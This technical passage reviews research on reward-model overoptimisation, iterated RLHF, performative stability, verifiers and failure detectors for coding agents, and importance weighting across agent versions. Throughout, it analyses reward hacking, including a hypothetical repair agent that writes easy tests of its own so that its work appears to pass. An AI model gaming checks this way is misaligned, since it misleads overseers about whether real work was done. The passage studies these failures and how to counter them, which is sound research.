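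Suppose that in 1% of A's runs, the agent writes a few easy tests of its own and passes them. The predictor gives these runs a 90% chance of success, because passing tests usually accompany a real fix, but only 10% of them succeed. For simplicity, suppose all other runs get a prediction of 30% and succeed 30% of the time. The mistake hardly shows in the averages, which are 30.6% predicted and 29.8% actual. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from A ideally multiplies the probability of each run τ by an exponential of its score:

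$$\pi_B(\tau) \propto \pi_A(\tau)\, e^{\lambda \hat r(\tau)}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predictor's score and λ sets how strongly training favours high-scoring runs. With λ = 10, training multiplies the odds of an overrated run by $e^{6} \approx 403$, which raises the share of such runs from 1% to 80%. The average prediction rises to 78% while the actual success rate falls to 14%. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

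### Frozen reward models

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games using a reward model that learned from comparisons between clips of less than two seconds. In most experiments, a program with access to the game score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. The agent supplied new clips throughout training, so the reward model changed as the agent did.

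Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with a changing reward model, even though a finished one should make learning easier. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rewarded. When the reward model kept learning, they saw only temporary drops of this kind, since the annotator could mark down an exploit once it became common.

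Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The researchers optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

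$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning and

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for choosing the best of n answers, with different values of α and β in each case. They proposed the second formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The first formula peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 20 nats, 1.8 standard deviations above the original policy's average, and falls back to that average by about 150 nats. The proxy score keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

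Noise in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the true reward still rises with the score on average, only more slowly. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each one-point rise in the score brings an average rise of 0.8 points in the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is covariate shift, except that training the policy causes the shift.

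### More comparisons from the old agent

Labelling more of the original policy's outputs helps, but slowly. In the 2022 experiments, proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Training on four times as many comparisons did substantially better, while making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

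Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M and the allowed divergence K. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of answers is relevant to any one prompt. The gain over the original policy is then at most

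$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can do no better on average than pick the best of those. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the natural logarithm of 2pM is 8.7, so in this model a divergence beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise the limit on the gain. Doubling the data raises the limit by only 4%.

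To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for M itself. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. The proof also assumes that the choice of which pairs to compare doesn't depend on information about the rewards. Sampling new pairs from an improved policy breaks this assumption, so the limit applies to collecting more of A's data but not to collecting B's.

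### The retraining loop

Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves turns reward modelling into a loop:

1. The current policy attempts each task at least twice.
2. People, or a checker, decide which attempt is better.
3. A new reward model trains on these comparisons, usually together with the earlier ones.
4. The policy trains on the new reward model's scores for a limited number of steps, and the loop starts again.

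This loop is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It resembles DAgger, but people judge what the policy did instead of correcting it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same in every round, the gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

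so the loop adds βd log k. With the invented values above, a policy that travels to d = 10 (100 nats) with one reward model ends at 0.8, and one that retrains the reward model halfway ends at 3.6. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so the benefit per round shrinks even though the formula has no ceiling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected it to fail for very short rounds and did not test it.

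Published accounts show that laboratories have used such loops. A team at Anthropic led by Yuntao Bai retrained its reward model on fresh human comparisons in 2022, partly because the model was unreliable on high-scoring answers, of which it had seen few. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whose own method reweights old comparisons instead of collecting new ones, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 in several rounds. Each round included a step that trained the policy directly on preferences. These examples are from 2022 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of what laboratories do now.

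### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds and compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next. The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the judge chose between them, and a new reward model trained on the choices. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds and scored the policies on 2,000 other instructions.

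| What carries over | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | latest round only; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round; all rounds joined | joining all rounds was best, chiefly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | the latest; the average or the lowest score of all so far; one model with averaged weights | little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | the original; the latest; a blend of the latest round's starting and final weights | the original was the most reliable |

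All three ways of combining comparisons helped. At distances beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, meaning that training had made the policy worse overall. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same distances, whichever data the reward model was trained on.

Joining the rounds may have worked best simply because it gave the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the joined set had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two methods had 1,000, fewer than the 2,000 or so that the proxies in the 2022 study needed to do much better than chance. Comparing the two methods with 1,000 comparisons is a fairer test of old data, and there a sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest round alone. So old comparisons did no harm when they replaced some of the new ones. Since the company has already paid for them, it should keep them all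 and accept the longer training time. This advice would not suit a success predictor, because label change can make A's old outcomes wrong for B.

The options for combining reward models mattered more at the larger size. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or lowest score across all the reward models performed almost as well as joining the data. But both methods require running every past reward model on every answer during training, so they save less than they seem to.

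The choice of starting policy could make the whole loop fail. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds even though the reward models had new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. When the answers are nearly identical, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward and the judge has little to compare. The blended start improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover.

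Restarting from the original policy avoids this problem because only the comparisons and the reward model carry over. It also makes the older comparisons more useful, since the restarted policy begins in the states they cover. However, every round repeats the early training, and the policy can improve only as far as one round takes it. The company would start each new version from the same checkpoint as the last one, but train it with a better reward model.

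Most methods gained little after the third round. By then the average scores of the reward model and the judge had moved closer together, but some overoptimisation remained in every version. Wolf and colleagues also put the two models' scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions grew apart again once the policy had moved far enough from the data. This comparison can also miss errors, because a reward model that gave the judge's scores to the wrong answers would still match the judge's distribution perfectly.

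### What small models and a simulated judge leave open

The policy in these experiments is tiny by current standards, and it wrote single answers of at most 256 tokens. A 30-turn repair agent has many more ways to raise its score. Policy size may matter less than expected, though the evidence is weak. In the 2022 experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence. But those models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

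The simulated judge is a bigger limitation. Its choices define the right answer, so retraining on them always moves the reward model in the right direction. Human labellers make mistakes that an agent can exploit, such as approving a fix because the explanation sounds convincing. New labels can't correct an exploit that also fools the labellers, and more rounds of retraining may only train the reward model to make the same mistake.

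Ibarz and colleagues compared human annotators with their scoring program. Agents trained on either kind of label did about equally well in most games, but human labels gave clearly worse results in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. Some annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These labels trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, annotators also penalised the character's death, which the game score does not.

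### When repeated retraining settles

Even with perfect labels, retraining may never converge, because each new reward model changes the policy and therefore the data for the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies predictors that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank charges risky borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model.

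Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows from using it. The data are ε-sensitive if a change in the parameters moves the data at most ε times as far:

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Two more numbers describe the loss. Its curvature in θ is at least γ, and its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. Repeated retraining therefore settles on a single stable model if

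$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The data must not change too much in response to the model. If any of the conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

A model with one parameter shows both outcomes. Let θ be the reward model's score for runs in which the agent writes its own tests. Suppose that the higher this score, the more carelessly B uses the trick, so that the true success rate of such runs is 0.9 − sθ. Retraining with squared error sets the score to the success rate in the latest data:

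$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.9 - s\,\theta_t$$

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and the sensitivity ε is s, so the condition is s < 1. If the first score is 0.8 and s = 0.5, the next scores are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.575, and they approach 0.6, where the prediction is correct. If s = 1, the scores alternate between 0.8 and 0.1 forever. The company would see B adopt the trick in one round and drop it in the next, and its reward model would always be one round out of date.

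Reinforcement learning tends to make the data very sensitive to the reward model. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in a reward model can greatly change the policy that scores best on it, so their loop generally does not meet the condition. In the exponential formula at the start of this section, changing the score of one kind of run by a small amount can change that kind's share of B's runs by up to λ/4 times that amount, or 2.5 times when λ = 10. Training the policy less between rounds reduces λ, so the company has a reason to prefer many short rounds to a few long ones.

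Neural networks don't meet the curvature condition either. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes it by defining sensitivity differently. Retraining can still work when the conditions aren't met, though it is no longer guaranteed to. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the restarted loop improved steadily.

A retraining loop can also settle on a poor agent. Suppose the reward model gives a 10% chance of success to runs in which the agent rewrites a function from scratch, when 80% of them would succeed. Training makes B avoid such runs, so they disappear from the new data and nothing corrects the score. The reward model can then score everything B does correctly, while B still avoids an approach that works. Retraining corrects overrated behaviour because the agent does more of it, which puts it in the new data, but examples of underrated behaviour have to come from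 somewhere else. Ibarz and colleagues made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye* from comparisons alone, and needed an expert's demonstrations to show the agent parts of the game it would not have found. The company could likewise label a few runs by other agents in each round, including some that the reward model scores low.

### Updating the reward model during policy training

Recent methods shorten the rounds of retraining so much that the reward model changes during a single training run. *Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one updated alongside the policy, using mathematics problems with known answers. With the fixed model, the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Updating the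 reward model prevented the drop in accuracy, but stopping the fixed-model run early would have given about the same result.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also improves the two models together to counter distribution shift. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats the loop as a game between the policy and the reward model, and adds a penalty aimed at how strongly the reward model's parameters react to retraining. In the condition of Perdomo and colleagues, a penalty of this kind addresses how far the reward model moves when the data change. It therefore complements shorter rounds, which reduce how far the data move when the reward model changes.

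These methods differ in where the new labels come from, and that may matter more than how often the reward model is updated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that rewards a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without external human preference data. It also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. The reward model's measured error would then fall while the agent's real work got no better. To notice this, the company would also have to check a random sample of runs, using people or tests that play no part in the training.

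When people can't label fast enough, a language model can look for exploits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate model reads training rollouts, mainly those that training is currently reinforcing, and describes each suspicious pattern. A judge model then checks new rollouts for these patterns and lowers the reward of any that match. The reward model stays the same, and training continues while the list of penalties grows. For the repair agent, one entry might penalise runs whose only passing tests are ones the agent wrote. This penalty can take effect with the next batch of rollouts, whereas retraining the reward model would first need enough labelled examples of the exploit.

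## Predicting success and failure across agent versions

Many predictors judge an agent without helping to train it. The company might use one to choose the best of several finished repairs, to warn an engineer that a run is going wrong, or to pick the tasks on which B most needs testing. Here B isn't rewarded for raising the predictor's score, so training doesn't push it towards behaviour the predictor overrates. Old data can therefore stay useful for longer, and can be better than new data for predicting rare failures.

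### Finding rare failures with data from weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that fail too rarely for a predictor to learn from their failures. In simulation, one agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and another controlled a humanoid and failed if it fell. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training on fewer than 300,000. Random testing would need more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall.

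Earlier versions of each agent had failed more often, and the training process had already recorded their runs. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on these records to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition (the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose), how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training process was adding to the agent's actions. To test the final agent, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

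| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |

The method assumes that the earlier agents fail in ways related to the final one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that splits into two factors:

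$$f(x, v) = g(x)\,h(v)$$

Here g measures how dangerous the starting condition x is, and h measures how prone version v is to failure. If h falls a hundredfold during training, the most dangerous track stays the same, and the weak versions provide a hundred times as many failures per episode for learning g. An error in h multiplies every prediction for the final agent by the same number, so it doesn't affect which track the search picks.

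Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, and the method would fail if the final agent's failures were nothing like the earlier ones. But in these two tasks, the ranking of conditions by risk carried over well from the earlier agents to the final one. When Uesato and colleagues chose the riskiest condition from ten times as many candidates, the median search became another 1.7 times faster for driving and 2.4 times faster for the humanoid. Adding candidates would not have helped if the top of the ranking had been wrong.

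A simpler method is to rerun the final agent on the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one agent it found none. An agent can learn to handle the cases it trained on and still fail on similar ones. The company could likewise miss B's failures if it tested B only on the tasks that A failed.

The predictor can also help to estimate how often the final agent fails. Testing mostly risky conditions would exaggerate the rate, so each failure receives an importance weight:

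$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i \qquad\text{where}\qquad q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

In this formula, p(x) is how often condition x normally occurs, q(x) is how often the test uses it, and $c_i$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. If the predictor f is inaccurate, the estimate is noisier but still correct on average, provided f is above zero wherever the agent can fail. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

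They also used these estimates to choose among 50 checkpoints of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the checkpoints had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. With the predictor, they found a checkpoint that was over three times as reliable as the ones random testing selected. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, so the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice.

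The agent changed between training and test in this study, but all its versions came from one training run. B may differ from A more than these versions differ from each other.

### Ranking states and giving probabilities

A predictor can rank B's states correctly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the company's predictor is perfect for A, and B's odds of success are six times A's in every state.

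| State | A's chance of success, and the predictor's output | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No bug found after 20 turns | 10% | 40% |
| Bug found but not fixed | 40% | 80% |
| Fix written and the failing test now passes | 70% | 93% |

If the company has three of B's runs in these states and can finish only one, the predictor assigns the highest chance of success to the right one. If the company instead stops every run with a predicted chance below one half, it makes the wrong decision in the middle row. This problem would show up in the calibration error but not in AUROC.

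The order of the states can change too. Suppose A succeeded 5% of the time after a broken package installation, and retraining taught B to repair the installation, so B succeeds 85% of the time. This state now belongs above "bug found but not fixed", but the predictor still ranks it last. Developers often retrain an agent to correct its worst weaknesses, so the states where A scored lowest may be the most likely to change rank.

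### Choosing among finished attempts

In software research, a "verifier" is a predictor that reads a finished run and estimates whether it solved the task. The agent makes several attempts, and the system submits the one the verifier scores highest. Because the runs are finished, a new agent changes the distribution of runs the verifier sees (covariate shift), but not whether a given run solved the task.

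*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an early comparison of training data for verifiers, which choose among an agent's attempts. The agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt. A verifier trained on a mixture of the agent's own runs and runs by GPT and Claude raised this to about 27% by choosing among eight attempts. A verifier trained only on GPT and Claude runs levelled off near 22%, and one trained only on the agent's own runs gave a moderate gain.

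This suggests that a verifier needs runs from the agent it will judge, but the amount of data may explain part of the difference. The GPT and Claude runs included 443 successes, and the agent's own included 875. If each verifier used all the runs available to it, the mixture was also the largest dataset.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found much less dependence on the agent. They tested verifiers on two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, with 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue. The verifiers' training runs came from the tested model, from Claude Sonnet 4, or from a mixture. Without a verifier, Flash solved 51.6% of the issues and Max 67.0%.

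| Tested model | Source of training runs | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) | Issues solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | the tested model | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Flash | mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Max | the tested model | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Max | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Max | mixture | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

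A verifier trained only on Claude's runs ranked the Qwen runs almost as well as one trained on the tested model's own runs. Its calibration error was somewhat lower than the other verifier's on Flash but more than twice as high on Max. The company could not have predicted either calibration result from the AUROC, which measures only ranking.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gill and colleagues, whose predictors lost about 0.06 of AUROC on unfamiliar models. One difference is that Shum and colleagues computed AUROC over all 16,000 runs together, so a verifier could score well just by recognising hard issues. But choosing the best of 32 attempts depends only on how the verifier ranks attempts at the same issue, and the verifiers trained on Claude's runs were only 0.4 points behind on that too. They therefore seem to have ranked attempts almost as well despite this particular change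 of agent.

The final SWE-RM verifier was trained on Qwen3-Coder and Claude runs. Shum and colleagues also tested it on a different agent, OpenHands-LM-32B. Its AUROC was 0.748, compared with 0.783 on Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.768 on Qwen3-Coder-Max, and its calibration error was 0.080 instead of about 0.05. Both measures were slightly worse on the unfamiliar agent, but this may be because some agents are harder to judge than others.

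The SWE-Gym verifier did badly when Shum and colleagues applied it to the newer agents. In 2024, it had raised the share of issues its own agent solved from 20.6% to 32.0% by choosing among 16 attempts. When it chose among 32 attempts by Flash and Max, the chosen attempts solved 51.2% and 65.4% of issues, slightly less than single attempts did. Yet its AUROC was 0.776 and 0.752, close to that of the new verifier. A pooled AUROC can still look good when a verifier has become useless for choosing among attempts at the same issue.

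Longer transcripts may be part of the reason, since an old verifier can fail on a new agent just because the agent writes more. Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on runs of up to 32,000 tokens. Shum and colleagues varied how much text their own verifier could read, and found that only 12.5% of the test runs fit within 32,000 tokens, compared with 99.5% within 128,000.

Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes made worse choices as the number of attempts grew. Shum and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar runs, because a single bad attempt with a very high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly. The company has only 1,000 runs, so it should check whether choosing among more of B's attempts helps.

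Good results on new tasks don't show that a verifier will work on a new agent. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier on part of a collection of 258,000 runs and tested it on issues absent from the training data. The verifier judged 78% of the runs correctly but recognised only 64% of the failures. Always answering "success" would have been right 66% of the time. On R2E-Gym, one of the three task collections, the verifier was right 62% of the time, while always answering "success" would have been right 68% of the time. Every run came from the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in the same framework, so the results don't show how well the verifier would judge a later version of the agent.

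*LatentSift* (2026) avoids the problem by treating each agent separately. It judges an agent's attempts using 1,383 successful runs, 1,383 failed runs and the agent's hidden states, all collected during that agent's training. A company using this method would probably have to collect this data again for B, because retraining changes the hidden states.

### Warnings and diagnoses of single steps

Some predictors guide the agent while it is still working. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained a small critic model to do this for coding agents. A critic trained only on runs by an agent called CWM still helped two other models, raising the share of SWE-bench Verified issues they solved by 3.6 points for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and 2.6 points for Qwen3-32B. Training on runs from more than one agent gave a larger overall gain. These figures measure the agents' performance with the critic's help, not how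 often the critic was right.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, built a detector that checks each action before the agent executes it. They recorded runs by GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on household tasks, a text game, simulated science experiments and travel planning. They labelled the actions with six kinds of error, such as repeating an earlier action or acting before a necessary condition holds. They then joined the runs into a graph, with actions as nodes and observations as edges, and trained a neural network to classify the next action. If the network predicts an error, the agent receives a warning and chooses again.

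The detector's accuracy ranged from 62% to 93%, and it beat every other method in 10 of the 12 combinations of agent and benchmark. The warnings raised the agents' task completion by 14.69% on average. But the main results report accuracy separately for each agent and include no detector trained on one agent and tested on another, so they don't measure what happens when the agent changes.

A label such as "repeats an earlier action" describes the action itself, so it would stay correct for B. But an agent that reconsiders its actions after a warning no longer behaves like the agent in the recorded runs, so switching the detector on changes the policy. Zheng and colleagues still reported a gain in task completion, which is evidence that the warnings helped after that change.

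A related task is to find the step that caused a finished run to fail. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for this on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs and tested it on four other benchmarks. On the two parts of the Who&When benchmark, the model ranked the true cause first 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier method. The agent systems in these benchmarks probably differ from those in the training data, but the tasks differ too, so we can't tell from the scores how much changing the agent alone reduces accuracy.

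Unlike detectors that read the agent's own hidden states, ReCast passes the transcript through a separate language model with fixed weights and uses that model's hidden states, so retraining the agent doesn't change the representation of the same text. Its labels can still change with the agent, because Jin and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would let the system finish successfully, and that depends on which agent continues from the correction. Suppose agent A reads the wrong file at turn 8 and breaks a working fix at turn 20. If A would break the fix again even after a correction at turn 8, the root cause is turn 20. If agent B would continue from the corrected turn 8 without breaking the fix, the root cause moves to turn 8.

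The same question about a change of agent applies to robot failure detectors. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested one on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The detector was a simple classifier, trained on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Covering part of the simulated camera image reduced the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within failed runs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.972 when the image was partly covered and, without retraining, 0.689 when the image was shifted instead.

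OpenVLA's weights stayed the same throughout, so this experiment tests a change in the images, not in the agent. Even the 0.972 is probably too high an estimate for new runs, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed.

The experiment does show that a detector can rank well and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with normal images. Warnings were active on 2.63% of the steps in those runs, but the detector still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, because a long run gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. If the company's detector gave a false alarm on 3% of turns, it would average almost one per 30-turn run.

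### Recalibrating for a new version

A threshold chosen on A's runs can stop too many of B's runs or too few, so the company should set it again with outcomes from B. If the ranking still holds, this takes far less data than training a new predictor. A common method keeps the old score and fits two numbers, a and b, to the new outcomes:

$$\log\frac{f_B}{1-f_B} = a\,\log\frac{f_A}{1-f_A} + b$$

Here $f_A$ is the old prediction and $f_B$ the corrected one. If a is positive, the states keep the same order. In the invented example, a is 1 and b is the logarithm of 6, about 1.79, which turns 10%, 40% and 70% into 40%, 80% and 93%.

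The company can use the 100 outcomes from the fresh-label test to make a rough correction. If it knew that a was 1 and the three states were equally common, its estimate of B's 80% would typically fall between 71% and 87%. Estimating a as well would widen the range. Even the rough correction is enough to show that the company should not stop B in that state.

Recalibration can't fix a wrong ranking, so the company should check the ranking before it relies on the correction, preferably by comparing runs of the same task. After a broken installation, for example, the predictor gives B a 5% chance of success, and the same correction raises this only to 24%, although B succeeds 85% of the time. The company would still stop those runs. To learn that this is a mistake, it would need to see how B's runs turn out after broken installations.

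## Working with old data when new labels are unavailable

The company can't always find out how B's runs turn out. Many repair tasks have no tests, human reviewers may cost too much, or the company may want a usable predictor before it lets B run. It then has only A's labelled rollouts to work with. The company can reweight them to resemble B's, limit how much B differs from A, or choose inputs for the predictor that depend less on the agent.

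### Importance weights

Importance weighting trains on all of A's runs but counts each one in proportion to how much likelier it is under B than under A. For any loss ℓ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_B}[\ell(\tau)] = \sum_\tau \pi_A(\tau)\,\frac{\pi_B(\tau)}{\pi_A(\tau)}\,\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_A}[w(\tau)\,\ell(\tau)]$$

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to both agents in the same way, so its part cancels:

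$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_B(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_A(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

In the earlier example of two agents that differ only in testing, A runs the tests before submitting in 50% of its runs and B in 90%. A's runs with the tests therefore get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and its runs without them get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. To compute these weights, the company needs A's logged probabilities and B's probabilities for the same actions. It can get B's by passing A's transcripts through B's network, without producing any new runs from B.

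Unequal weights waste data, because runs with small weights hardly count. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four rollouts with equal weights have an effective sample size of four. With weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their effective size is about 1.2. In the example with the tests, the effective size is 61% of the sample, so A's 1,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 610 equally weighted ones. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), this equivalence is accurate only under mild conditions, such as a weak correlation between the weights and the quantities they multiply.

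### Long runs and effective sample size

Weights multiply along a run, so small differences between the agents add up. Suppose the logarithm of each step's ratio is normally distributed with variance 0.01, independently of the other steps. The ratio at a typical step is then within about 10% of 1. Over T steps, the log weight has variance v = 0.01T. Importance weights average 1, which fixes the mean of the log weight at −v/2, and the average squared weight is then $e^{v}$. The effective share of the sample is

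$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-v} = e^{-0.01\,T}$$

After 30 steps, about 74% of the sample remains effective. This falls to 37% after 100 steps, 5% after 300, and about 0.005% after 1,000, which would make A's 1,000 rollouts equivalent to less than one rollout. A single turn by a language model can contain 1,000 tokens, so the same variance per token would leave almost none of the sample effective after one such turn.

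*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon". *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of runs needed can grow as fast as $2^T$, even after dividing the weights by their sum. For 30 turns, $2^T$ is about a billion. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), no method can avoid exponential growth in general without extra assumptions about the problem.

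Divergence between the old and new agents also limits the effective sample size. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that n rollouts give an effective sample size of at most $n/e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence over a whole rollout. At 6.9 nats, 1,000 rollouts give an effective sample size of at most about one. Policies trained against a reward model often diverge much further, up to about 200 nats in the iterated experiments.

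The effective share can be smaller in practice than the formula for normally distributed log ratios predicts. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked per-token ratios while training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. At step 11, the average log ratio was −0.15. The formula gives an effective share of 74% for that value, but the measured share had fallen below 50%. Most tokens had similar probabilities under both policies, but a few had very different ones.

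### Flattened weights

One way to keep more of the sample is to raise each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the weights are unchanged, and at η = 0 every run counts equally. If the log weights are normal, the effective share becomes

$$e^{-\eta^2 v}$$

so η = 0.2 raises it from 0.005% to 67% for runs of 1,000 steps.

The price is bias. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, point out that flattened weights are exact weights for a policy that lies between the two agents:

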